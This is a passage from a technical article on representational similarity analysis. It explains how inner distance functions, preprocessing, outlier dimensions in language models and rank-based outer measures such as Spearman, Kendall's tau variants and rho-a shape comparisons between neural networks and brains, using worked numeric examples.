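| Sign of the first unit flipped | (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 added to every unit | (4, 3, 3) and (3, 4, 3) | −0.50 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 3) added to both | (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.41 |

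Flipping the sign of a unit's activation is a reflection, and in some networks it can be done without changing the function the network computes. The tanh function, a common nonlinearity in older networks, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of a tanh unit's incoming weights, offset and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different correlation distances for the same inputs.

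Units that respond to neither of two inputs still affect the Pearson correlation between the inputs' activation patterns. If each input activates a single, different unit in a layer of D units, the correlation is −1/(D − 1), which is −0.5 for three units and −0.002 for 512. The dependence on axes is slight when each pattern's mean is close to zero relative to its spread across units, because correlation then nearly equals cosine. It can be larger after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, because all the activations are then zero or positive.

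These examples qualify the invariances given by Klabunde and colleagues, who define a translation as adding the same arbitrary vector to every pattern. Their overview of measures lists RSA with its original functions as invariant to translation, and their appendix lists Pearson correlation the same way. This is true for shifts that are equal across units, such as (3, 3, 3), but not for shifts such as (0, 0, 3). The overview correctly lists the original RSA as not invariant to rotation. The appendix appears to list Pearson correlation as invariant to rotation, but the sign flip is a counterexample. Cosine similarity has both invariances if the analyst first subtracts each unit's mean over the inputs.

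*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes RSA as invariant to rotation whenever the underlying proximity is Euclidean. Correlation distance does not meet this condition.

### Preprocessing as part of the function

Analysts often transform the activations before computing similarities. These transformations can alter the similarity matrix as much as changing the similarity formula can, so they are part of the inner similarity function even when a paper describes them under another heading.

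*Subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs* shifts every pattern by the same amount, so Euclidean distances stay the same, but cosines can change greatly. For the patterns a = (1, 0), b = (5, 0) and c = (0, 1), the mean pattern is (2, 0.33), and subtracting it gives a = (−1, −0.33), b = (3, −0.33) and c = (−2, 0.67). The cosine of a and b falls from 1 to −0.91, and that of a and c rises from 0 to 0.80. The nearest neighbor of a by cosine is now c, as it is by Euclidean distance.

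Centering makes the similarity of two inputs depend on all the other inputs. If a fourth input produces the pattern (−6, −1), the mean of the four patterns is exactly zero, so centering does nothing and b is again the nearest neighbor of a. The analyst therefore needs to decide whether the mean of this set of inputs is a meaningful origin. If 90 of 100 pictures show animals, the mean pattern lies close to the animal patterns, and a different mix of pictures would move it.

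"Subtracting the mean" can also mean subtracting from each pattern its own average across units. Pearson correlation already includes that step, so doing it beforehand doesn't affect correlations, but it does change Euclidean distances. Subtracting the mean pattern changes correlations but not Euclidean distances. A methods section needs to specify which mean the researchers subtracted.

*Standardizing units.* Dividing each unit's centered activations by their standard deviation over the inputs gives every unit the same average influence on the squared Euclidean distance. The result is a Mahalanobis distance that uses the units' variances and ignores their correlations. Standardizing prevents a few high-variance units from dominating, but it can also amplify trivial ones, since a unit that varies between 0 and 0.001 gets as much weight as one that varies between 0 and 10.

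Standardizing also makes Euclidean distance depend on the axes. Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 100 and 1. Standardizing equalizes the variances, which changes the geometry a great deal. If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, each unit has a variance of 50.5, so standardizing divides both by the same number and preserves the geometry up to scale.

*Normalizing rows.* Dividing each pattern by its own length puts all the patterns at distance 1 from the origin. Since a·a = b·b = 1 and a·b = cos(a, b), the squared distance becomes

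d(a, b)² = 1 + 1 − 2a·b = 2 − 2cos(a, b)

After normalization, the Euclidean distance always falls as the cosine rises, so both functions rank all pairs of inputs in the same order, and a rank correlation between matrices gives the same score with either. In the running example, normalizing turns (5, 0) into (1, 0), which makes a and b identical, so both functions now give the same nearest neighbor.

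The Euclidean distance between two unit-length patterns is the square root of 2 − 2cos(a, b). Because this is not linear in the cosine, a Pearson correlation between matrices can differ a little depending on whether they contain Euclidean or cosine distances. Squaring the Euclidean distances removes the difference. If the analyst subtracts each pattern's mean before normalizing, the squared distance is 2 − 2r(a, b), which is twice the correlation distance.

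### When one unit determines the cosine

In language models, a few units can be so much more active than the rest that they largely determine the similarity values. Researchers call a layer's units its dimensions, because each one is an axis of the activation space.

Suppose every pattern has an extra unit with the same large value M. As M grows, all the arrows turn toward that axis and all the cosines approach 1. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses this argument to explain why certain outlier patterns in image models look alike across unrelated pictures. Differences among the cosines do remain, but they take on a new meaning. For M much larger than the other activations,

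1 − cos(a, b) ≈ d(a, b)² / 2M²

Cosine distance thus becomes a scaled-down copy of squared Euclidean distance and now depends on length. In the running example, adding a third unit with the value 10 changes the nearest neighbor of (1, 0) from (5, 0) to (0, 1). The patterns (1, 0, 10) and (5, 0, 10) have a cosine of 0.93, while (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine of 0.99.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension contributes to cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models with 768 dimensions per layer. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, aᵢbᵢ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so they could average each dimension's share over 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words and word pieces). In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's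 final layer, the dominant dimension had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, had no comparable dimension.

A large but constant activation would raise every cosine without determining which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the dominant dimensions and checked how well cosines computed from the remaining dimensions explained the original cosines. With one dimension removed, the remaining 767 explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosines in XLNet's final layer and 4.6% in BERT's second-to-last layer. In GPT-2's final layer, the remaining dimensions explained 82% with one removed and 23% with three removed. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, which highly variable activations can affect but constant ones cannot.

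These dimensions had much less influence on the models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted words hardly changed, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. Their activations depended strongly on whether a token was a period or came first in the text. An analyst could therefore think a matrix reflects word meaning when it mostly reflects punctuation and position.

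Standardizing worked best. It brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost all layers. The later layers then matched those ratings about as well as the middle ones, so earlier reports that the final layers lose information about meaning may have resulted from the similarity function. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also had very high variance. Replacing activations with their ranks within each pattern also helped, though often less than standardizing.

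Newer models vary widely in the size of their largest activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. When a model has such large activations in its middle layers, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, whereas it takes hundreds of directions in models without them. The same inner similarity function may therefore summarize a whole layer in one model and little more than a single direction in another.

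Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, show how much this can distort a comparison between models. They extracted a "negation direction", the average difference between the activations for negated and affirmative sentences, in each of four languages. They then computed the cosines between the four languages' directions, before and after setting the single largest dimension to zero:

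| Model | Mean cosine, all dimensions | Mean cosine, largest dimension removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.658 | 0.657 |

With all dimensions included, the two larger Gemma models seem to represent negation almost identically across languages, and the smallest much less similarly. After one dimension is removed, the cosines for all six models fall between 0.64 and 0.68. The smallest model's cosine rose because the removed dimension was large in some languages and small in others, so an outlier dimension can lower the cosine as well as raise it.

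Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the outlier dimension mattered for negation. They could make a model add or drop a "not" in translation by adding or subtracting the negation direction, and this worked about equally well without the outlier dimension. Across all the tests on the Gemma models, removing it changed the success rate by at most 4 percentage points. These cosines compare directions instead of responses to single inputs, but they are calculated the same way as in RSA.

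Researchers often represent a word or sentence by averaging the activations over its tokens, but a single token can dominate that average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that in models that process text from left to right, one early token dominated so strongly that the cosine was about 1.000 for essentially any two words. The researchers excluded the first position to get usable values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the activation pattern of such a token keeps nearly the same direction whatever the input, which helps explain the effect.

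Checking each unit's share of the similarity before running an RSA on a language model is sensible. But routinely removing every dominant unit goes too far, because a unit with large activations may also carry information the model uses. Timkey and van Schijndel note that zeroing a dominant dimension often changed the model's predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, although its effect was far smaller than its share of the cosine.

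### What "the same representation" should mean

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) treats two representations as equivalent if a transformation from a chosen set turns one into the other. The set might contain only reorderings of units, all rotations, or all invertible linear maps. An analyst can choose the set first and then look for an inner function with matching invariances.

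Rotation invariance makes sense if we care about the information available to a linear readout. A readout with weights w computes a·w from the activations a, and after a rotation Q the weights wQ give the same result, since (aQ)·(wQ) = a·w. The new weights have the same norm as the old ones, so the information is just as easy to extract. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) mentions another argument, that rotations do not affect the dynamics of gradient descent.

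The argument against rotation invariance is that individual units may be meaningful. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes stand for scales such as bright to dark, which a rotation would mix up. A ReLU also acts on each unit separately, so rotating its inputs generally changes its output. Evidence that separately trained networks develop the same features up to a reordering of units suggests that the axes are often not arbitrary. A researcher interested in single units should match them directly, because Euclidean and cosine matrices contain no information about the axes. Correlation distance depends on the axes only through the direction in which all units are equally active, so it barely tests whether single units agree.

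Invariance to all invertible linear maps has a similar justification. Klabunde and colleagues report that its advocates argue a following linear layer could undo any such map, leaving the network's behavior unchanged. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* favors this invariance as the natural choice for studying identifiability, which is how far a model's outputs determine its internal representation.

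The main objection to invariance under invertible maps is that it discards too much information. Such a map can shrink a dominant direction until it matters no more than a negligible one. According to *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Simon Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that ignoring the difference between dominant and negligible directions makes trained and untrained networks look similar.

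The problem is most severe with few inputs. When the covariance is computed over the inputs, the Mahalanobis distances among (1, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1) are all exactly 2, because whitening is a linear map that turns any triangle into an equilateral one. The same happens with N inputs whenever their patterns spread over N − 1 dimensions, as they usually do in a layer with more units than inputs. (In such a layer the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse, so the analyst has to restrict it to the directions in which the patterns vary.) Every pair of inputs then gets the same distance, and the dissimilarity matrix contains no information about the network. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix keeps the distances from all being equal but gives up exact linear invariance.

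A narrower option is to standardize the units before computing Euclidean distances, which suits the symmetries of a ReLU layer better than the usual functions do. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and offset by a positive number multiplies its activation by that number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number keeps the network's function unchanged. The matrix can still change. In the running example, multiplying the first unit by 0.1 gives (0.1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and b becomes the nearest neighbor of a even under Euclidean distance. Standardizing removes this dependence on scale, but it also amplifies units that hardly vary.

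Shift invariance has a similar basis in how networks work. If a constant vector t is added to every activation vector a, a unit in the next layer with weights w and offset β computes (a + t)·w + β, which equals a·w + (β + t·w). A change in the offset can therefore absorb any constant shift. But centering the data removes the original zero point, which is sometimes meaningful. After a ReLU, zero means that a unit is inactive, and two inputs that activate entirely different units have a cosine of exactly 0.

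Ignoring the length of patterns is reasonable if differences in strength don't matter to the comparison, for example if some pictures just have higher contrast than others. Many language models also normalize a pattern's length before the next set of computations, so length has less effect in them. But length carries information in the dog and cat example, where it separates a hesitant answer from a confident one. For brain data, *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles in Vision Science* argues that patterns tend to spread outward from the origin, so their length is relevant to what they represent.

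Brain researchers can also choose an inner function based on how they think the region they study works. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that correlation would suit a region that normalizes its overall activity, which cells could do by inhibiting one another, while Euclidean distance would suit a region that matches its input against a fixed template. To test such ideas, they trained classifiers to identify the stimulus from fMRI patterns and recorded how often the most accurate type of classifier confused each pair of stimuli. For each region, they prefer the inner function whose similarities best predict these confusions.

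This test is not neutral, because a classifier is built on assumptions about which patterns are alike. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tried to limit the bias by choosing the type of classifier on accuracy alone, and they caution that the results depend on the tasks and stimuli. For an artificial network, a researcher could use the network's own errors instead. If its later layers often confuse two inputs, an inner function that places them far apart in an earlier layer probably weights differences that the network does not use.

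## The outer similarity function and the case for ranks

Once the matrices are complete, each system is represented by a list of N(N−1)/2 numbers, one for each pair of inputs. Several functions can compare two such lists, and they differ mainly in how much they assume the lists have in common.

### From a shared unit to order alone

The strictest comparison subtracts one matrix from the other and measures the size of the difference. Klabunde and colleagues write this as ‖S − S′‖, where the bars stand for a matrix norm, such as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 for identical matrices and has no upper limit. This method assumes that both matrices use the same unit, which may be reasonable for two snapshots of one network taken a few training steps apart, but is hardly reasonable for two separately trained networks or for a network and a brain.

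Cosine similarity doesn't require the two systems' distances to share a unit. Multiplying all of one system's distances by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, so only the ratios between distances matter. If dog and teapot are three times as far apart as dog and wolf in one system, the same should hold in the other. These ratios make sense only if a distance of zero always means that two inputs do not differ.

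Pearson correlation also doesn't depend on a fixed zero, since adding a constant to every distance doesn't change it. It assumes only that the two lists of distances have an increasing linear relationship. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients don't assume linearity and use only the order of the distances, regardless of their spacing.

The six distances of system A from the worked example, (1, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4), show what each function disregards. The table compares this list with altered copies of itself, using the straight-line distance between the lists in place of the norm:

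| Second list | Straight-line distance | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same distances | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every distance doubled | 10.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 added to every distance | 12.25 | 0.964 | 1 | 1 |
| Every distance squared | 53.37 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 1 |

The four functions are closely related. Straight-line distance, cosine and Pearson correlation are linked for these lists in the same way as for normalized activity patterns, and replacing the values with ranks first extends the link to Spearman correlation. Choosing an outer function therefore largely means choosing what to remove from the matrices before comparing them. Nili and colleagues use the link between the functions to find the matrix that agrees best with a group of subjects, which is the average of the subjects' matrices after the appropriate preprocessing.

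Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, match the outer similarity function to what a model predicts. Rank correlation suits a model that predicts only the order of the distances between pairs. Pearson correlation suits one that also predicts the relative sizes of the differences between distances, and cosine similarity suits one that predicts the ratios of distances, provided that the measured distances have an informative zero.

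*Comparing RDMs*, a documentation page for the Python package rsatoolbox, describes rank correlation as the lowest bar for a relationship between two matrices. This is true of perfect scores, because a cosine of 1 between two lists of varying distances implies a Pearson correlation of 1, which in turn implies a Spearman correlation of 1, and neither converse holds. Below 1, which measure gives the higher score can vary from case to case, so a Spearman score of 0.8 is not necessarily a weaker result than a Pearson score of 0.8.

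Cosine scores are particularly easy to misread. Distances are normally zero or positive, so the cosine between two lists of them is at least zero and usually high. If a system places every input equally far from every other, its distances contain no information about which inputs are alike, yet their cosine with system A's distances is 0.876. Pearson and Spearman correlations are undefined in this case because the system's distances don't vary.

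Unlike cosine, the correlations can also be strongly negative. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that every dissimilarity matrix has a perfect opposite, made by reversing the sign of each entry and adding a large enough constant. For example, subtracting system A's distances from 20 gives (19, 17, 13, 18, 14, 16). These are possible distances between four inputs, and their Pearson correlation with the originals is −1.

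### The argument for ranks

Nili and colleagues recommended rank correlation as the general choice, and many later studies followed them. Their argument has three parts:

1. The two systems share no scale.
2. A curve, rather than a straight line, may relate their distances.
3. So a model should have to predict only the order of the distances.

The claim about scale is sound, although Nili and colleagues largely assume it. In brain data, the size of the estimated distances depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which varies between subjects and even between scanning sessions. Networks lack a common scale too, because rescaling the units of a ReLU layer can double every Euclidean distance without changing what the network computes. But differences in scale rule out only the matrix norm. Cosine and Pearson also ignore scale, so the argument for ranks has to depend on the curve.

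Nili and colleagues consider it questionable to assume that a brain model's distances are linearly related to those measured with fMRI, unless the model also describes how the measurement works. Even if the model correctly predicts the geometry of a population of neurons, fMRI may reflect that geometry nonlinearly.

Rank correlation is unaffected by a nonlinearity only if the nonlinearity acts on the distances and preserves their order. But a measurement usually acts on the responses, before anyone computes a distance, and a distortion that preserves the order of the responses can still change the order of the distances.

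Suppose that system A's true activations are 0, 1, 3 and 7, and that the recorded signal compresses strong responses, giving log₂(1 + x) for an activation of x. The recorded values, 0, 1, 2 and 3, keep the order of the activations, but the distances between inputs change from (1, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4) to (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1). Inputs 3 and 4 are farther apart than inputs 1 and 3 in the true activations, but closer together in the recorded values. The nonlinearity lowers the Spearman correlation between the true and recorded distances to 0.77 and the Pearson correlation only to 0.81, even though only Pearson assumes a linear relationship.

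Nili and colleagues' argument works better when the numbers in the matrix are people's judgments about pairs. People who rate how different two pictures look may run out of room at the top of the scale, which compresses large differences. This compression acts directly on the dissimilarities and preserves their order, apart from ties. Something similar may apply to matrices built from reaction times or how often people confuse two pictures.

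An alternative to using ranks is to model the measurement. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* tested this with simulated voxels, each of which averaged the activations of nearby units in one layer of AlexNet. The task was to identify the layer that had generated the data. Some analyses that ignored the averaging systematically pointed to the wrong layer, while analyses that accounted for it gave the true layer the highest average score. Averaging can change the order of the distances as well as their sizes, so using ranks is no substitute for modeling the averaging.

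### When both systems are networks

When a researcher can read every activation in both networks, no measuring instrument can distort the distances. If two layers differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, their Euclidean distances are exactly proportional. A curved relationship between the distances therefore reflects a real difference between the networks.

The distances in two networks may be nonlinearly related, but a researcher needs a separate reason to ignore the shape of that relationship, such as a question that concerns only how the inputs are grouped. Cosine similarity is a natural starting point for comparing Euclidean distances from two fully observed layers, since zero means the same thing in both and only the scale is arbitrary.

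One source of nonlinearity remains, which is the use of a different inner function for each system. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* compares speech models with an acoustic map of vowels, using cosine distance for the models and Euclidean distance for the map. It describes Spearman correlation as the usual way to avoid assuming a linear relation between two distance scales. But a rank correlation still needs the two scales to increase together, and many inner functions do so only under special conditions:

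| Two inner functions | When they order all pairs of inputs alike |
|---|---|
| Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance | Always |
| Euclidean distance and Gaussian kernel | Always, after reversing the kernel's sign |
| Euclidean and cosine distance | If all patterns have the same length |
| Cosine and correlation distance | If every pattern averages zero across units |
| Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance | If the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity |

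When the condition fails, two distance measures can give uncorrelated rankings for the same patterns in the same layer. The patterns (1, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1) from the discussion of nearest neighbors have cosine distances of 0, 1 and 1, and Euclidean distances of 4, 1.41 and 5.10. The Spearman correlation between the two lists is exactly 0. Someone who used cosine distance for one network and Euclidean distance for an identical copy could conclude that the two have unrelated representations.

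### Changes to the inner function that cancel

If two inner functions order all pairs the same way, a rank-based outer function gives the same score with either one. More generally, applying any strictly increasing function to all the entries of a matrix preserves their ranks and therefore the score, even if the analyst applies a different such function to each matrix.

In the four-input example, squaring all the distances in systems A and B leaves the Spearman correlation at 1.000 but lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.923 to 0.915. Taking square roots instead raises the Pearson correlation to 0.930. These shifts are small, but because of them, a paper reporting a Pearson score for "Euclidean distance" needs to specify whether the distances were squared.

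The effect is larger with the Gaussian kernel. When its width σ is very large, the kernel behaves like squared distance, and the Pearson correlation between systems A and B is again 0.915. When σ is 1, the correlation is 1.000 to three decimals. At that width, the kernel assigns almost zero similarity to any two inputs more than about 4 apart, so moving the fourth input from 7 to 20 barely changes the similarities. The choice of σ therefore determines whether a Pearson correlation compares whole arrangements or only close neighbors, but it has no effect on a Spearman correlation.

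(There is one practical exception. The smallest similarities in system B are around 10⁻⁶³ or lower when σ is 1. Neural network software often stores numbers in a 32-bit format, which rounds values that small to zero. Three different distances would then become tied, and the Spearman score would fall.)

This cancellation does not cover changes the analyst makes to the activity patterns before computing distances. Standardizing the units, subtracting the mean pattern before taking cosines, or removing a dominant dimension can change which pairs are closest, and no outer function can undo that. If one dimension determines nearly all of a language model's cosines, it also determines nearly all of their ranks.

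The choices of inner and outer function therefore depend on each other. A researcher who uses Spearman correlation can ignore whether distances are squared and concentrate on centering and normalization, while one who uses Pearson correlation also has to justify the exact form of the distance.

### Tied distances

A tie occurs when two pairs of inputs have the same value in a matrix. Category models and rating scales with only a few steps produce many ties. A sparse ReLU layer can too, because many pairs of inputs may have a cosine of exactly 0.

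Rank correlations differ in how they treat ties, and this can change which model scores highest. Suppose six measured distances have ranks 1 to 6. A detailed model predicts the values (3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6), which are almost in the right order. A two-category model predicts (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which separates the three smallest distances from the three largest but leaves ties within each group.

| Outer function | Detailed model | Category model |
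|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's tau-c | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Kendall's tau-a is the easiest to follow. Six distances form 15 pairs. The detailed model puts 13 of these in the right order and 2 in the wrong order, so its score is (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73. The category model puts 9 in the right order and leaves 6 tied, so its score is 9 / 15 = 0.60. The detailed model leads because it puts 4 of the 6 pairs that the category model ties in the right order and only 2 in the wrong order.

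Under tau-a, a tie scores zero, the same as random guessing would on average. A finer distinction therefore raises a model's score if it is right more often than wrong. The other coefficients in the table adjust for ties in ways that give the category model credit for leaving pairs tied. Tau-b, for example, divides by a smaller number when there are ties, and tau-c gives the category model a perfect score because it does as well as a two-valued prediction can.

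Another reason Spearman's correlation favors ties is that they shrink its denominator, which raises the score. In the example, the data ranks have a sum of squared deviations from their mean of 17.5, while the category model's tied ranks, (2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5), have a sum of 13.5. The products of the paired deviations also sum to 13.5, so the correlation is 13.5 / √(17.5 × 13.5) = 0.88.

Nili and colleagues showed that this can lead to the wrong conclusion in a realistic analysis. They blended the matrix measured in human IT for 92 pictures with a matrix of category predictions, then constructed 92 patterns in a 100-dimensional space so that the distances between the patterns matched the blend. They added noise to these patterns to simulate data from 12 subjects. Because they had built the data, they could include the true matrix among the competing models.

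With tau-a, the true model scored significantly higher than every other candidate and was the only one to reach the noise ceiling. With Spearman correlation, two category models scored significantly higher than the true model, and all three fell within the ceiling range. A researcher using Spearman would have concluded that the simulated region represents little beyond categories, although it also contained structure within them.

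Spearman also favored category models in real fMRI data from four people. The true model is unknown there, so the result shows the same shift but doesn't prove which ranking is correct. Kriegeskorte's workshop slides include another simulation, which varied the noise level. In it, tau-a selected the true model over a simplified one with ties more often than Pearson, Spearman, tau-b or tau-c did.

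Tau-a has drawbacks of its own. A category model cannot reach a score of 1 on data without ties. In the six-distance example, the model scores 0.60, which is the highest score it can reach, so readers should not interpret the score as a 40% shortfall. Tau-a is also slow to compute, because a direct count considers every pair of distances. For 92 pictures, there are 4,186 distances and 8,759,205 comparisons, and a significance test may repeat the calculation thousands of times.

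*Statistical inference on representational geometries* introduced a faster alternative called rho-a, which is the average Spearman correlation over all random ways of breaking ties. This average has a simple formula, so no random draws are needed. Each tied value's expected rank is the average of the ranks that the tied values share, and once all ties are broken, the spread of the ranks is the same for every model. In the six-distance example, rho-a for the category model is 13.5 / 17.5 = 0.77. The detailed model has no ties, so its rho-a equals its Spearman correlation of 0.83, and it ranks above the category model.

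Rho-a also makes the noise ceiling easier to estimate. The upper bound of the ceiling requires the matrix that agrees best with all the subjects' matrices. For Spearman correlation, averaging the subjects' ranks gives this matrix directly. For tau-a, finding it is equivalent to a known problem in voting theory, combining many voters' rankings into the ranking that contradicts them least. No efficient method exists for this problem, so analysts generally use an approximation.

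The paper reports that the rank correlations otherwise perform similarly, and it recommends rho-a because it is fast to compute and its ceiling can be calculated exactly. Rho-a equals Spearman correlation when neither matrix has ties, so analysts lose nothing by using it routinely.

Software defaults make the problem easy to miss. The documentation for MNE-RSA's *mne_rsa.rsa*, a Python function for comparing brain data with models, lists Spearman as the default outer function and tau-a as an option. Nili and colleagues warn that Matlab's built-in Kendall function computes tau-b. If a methods section mentions only "Kendall's tau", readers can't tell whether the analysis favored models with ties.

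### Lost magnitudes

Rank correlations are tolerant because they discard information, most obviously the size of the distances. In the four-input example, any position above 6 for system B's fourth input gives the same order of distances as system A. The Spearman correlation would therefore still be 1.000 if that input were at a million instead of 20.

Near 6, however, moving the fourth input slightly, from 6.1 to 5.9, swaps the order of two almost equal distances, and the Spearman correlation with system A falls from 1.000 to 0.943. The Pearson correlation falls only from 0.992 to 0.986. Because rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, an enormous change that preserves the order has no effect on it, while a trivial change that swaps two distances does.

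Adding inputs reduces the freedom to change distances without changing their rank order only if the inputs occupy few dimensions. In a layer with at least N − 1 units, the distances between N inputs can have any rank order even if they all lie within 1% of each other. One network could therefore divide its inputs into widely separated clusters while another places them almost equally far apart, and the two sets of distances could still have a Spearman correlation of 1. Layers often have more units than an experiment has inputs, so this can happen in many real comparisons.

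### The weight of middling distances

Spearman correlation weights every step in rank equally. In a varied set of inputs, most pairs are a moderate distance apart, so the order of these pairs can dominate the score even when their distances barely differ.

Suppose two networks sort the same 1,000 pictures into the same classes, all equally large. Distances average 0.2 within a class and 1 between classes, and in both cases they vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. This small variation is unrelated in the two networks, so the classes are all they agree on. The expected scores depend on the number of classes:

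| Number of classes | Pairs within a class | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.9% | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 9.9% | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.03 | 0.70 |

With 100 classes, the Spearman correlation is barely above zero even though both networks group the pictures in exactly the same way. The 4,500 pairs within a class have the lowest ranks in both networks, but the order of the other 495,000 pairs in one network is unrelated to their order in the other. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the distances, so the gap of 0.8 between within-class and between-class distances counts for more than fluctuations of 0.05.

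Whether that makes Pearson better depends on the question. Someone asking how the classes relate to one another, such as whether cats are closer to dogs than to trucks, would want a low score here, because the networks share no such relations. Pearson correlation can hide this. With two classes, both scores are high even though the networks agree only on a single division. A researcher can separate the two kinds of agreement by also computing the score for between-class pairs alone, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did for subsets of pictures in their study of humans and monkeys.

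Researchers who care mainly about close neighbors can use measures based only on those. Klabunde and colleagues describe several. The simplest finds the k nearest neighbors of each input in both systems, divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct inputs in the two sets combined, and averages the result over inputs. If an input has 10 neighbors in each system and 7 are the same, its score is 7 / 13 = 0.54. In the example with 100 classes of 10 pictures, setting k to 9 gives the maximum score of 1. This measure ignores the order of the neighbors, so a variant weights the closest ones more heavily and penalizes differences in their ranks. The result depends on k, which researchers have to choose.

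### Few inputs, few possible scores

A rank correlation can take only certain values, and with few inputs the gaps between them are wide. For m distances without ties, Spearman correlation has a shortcut formula:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of distance i. These differences always add up to zero, so an even number of them are odd, and the sum of their squares is even. The smallest possible change in the sum is therefore 2, which changes the score by 12 / (m(m² − 1)).

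| Inputs | Distances (m) | Step in Spearman | Step in tau-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

Tau-a handles ties best, but it is the coarser coefficient for small experiments. It has larger steps because reversing the order of two neighboring distances changes its count by 2 out of only m(m − 1)/2 comparisons.

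*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* encountered this limit when it compared models on sets of five vowel categories. Every score was one of the permitted values, and four models had the same score. Those ties do not show that the four models represent vowels equally well. The paper's main effect, the advantage of trained speech models over simple spectral features, was about 0.05, which is only four steps between permitted values with five categories. Researchers cannot always solve the problem by adding categories, because some languages, including Spanish, have about five vowels.

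Significance tests need a minimum number of inputs. The usual test shuffles the input labels, and six inputs allow only 720 different orders. Nili and colleagues therefore consider seven inputs the minimum, and their toolbox requires 20. They note that a test across subjects could work with as few as four inputs, because the six distances between them allow an acceptable number of distinct scores, but they suggest using at least six inputs.

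### Comparing only the order in which clusters merge

*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, June 2026) introduces a measure that applies rank correlation to a small, selected part of the matrix. Wang and Hu use ranks, as RSA does, because the score then has fixed limits and does not depend on the scale of the distances, but they compare only the order in which inputs join into clusters.

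Suppose we raise a distance threshold from zero and connect any two inputs that lie closer than the threshold. Each of the N inputs starts as its own group. Groups merge as the threshold rises, and after N − 1 merges all the inputs belong to one group. The pairs whose connections cause these merges form a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the inputs.

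Wang and Hu find this tree for each system and take every pair of inputs directly linked in at least one of the two trees. For 1,000 inputs, that is at most 1,998 of the 499,500 pairs. Their measure, Normalized Topological Similarity, is the Spearman correlation over these pairs. One version compares the distances, and a looser version compares the thresholds at which the two inputs of each pair first belong to the same group. The measure leaves out most intermediate distances, because the trees need only links within clusters and the shortest links between clusters.

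In one illustration, two arrangements of points have clearly different shapes but merge in exactly the same sequence. The looser version of the new measure scores their similarity as 1, while centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares the magnitudes of inner products, gives about 0.68. Another test compared a single cluster of 300 points with versions split into 2 to 12 clusters. The new measure fell as the number of clusters rose, but CKA hardly changed.

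Wang and Hu also compared large language models. CKA gave a low similarity between a DeepSeek model and the Qwen2.5 family, even though the DeepSeek model was adapted from a Qwen2.5 model through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The distance-based version of their new measure gave a high similarity, consistent with that ancestry. However, they standardized the units before computing their measure, so some of the contrast may come from that step rather than from using the merge order. Separating the two effects would require testing both measures with the same preprocessing.

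Selecting so few pairs also makes the measure sensitive to individual inputs. One unusual picture halfway between two clusters can make them merge at about half the previous threshold. The same picture would hardly affect a Spearman correlation over all 499,500 distances, because it is involved in only 999 of them.

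## Correcting for noise and dependence, and the link to centered kernel alignment

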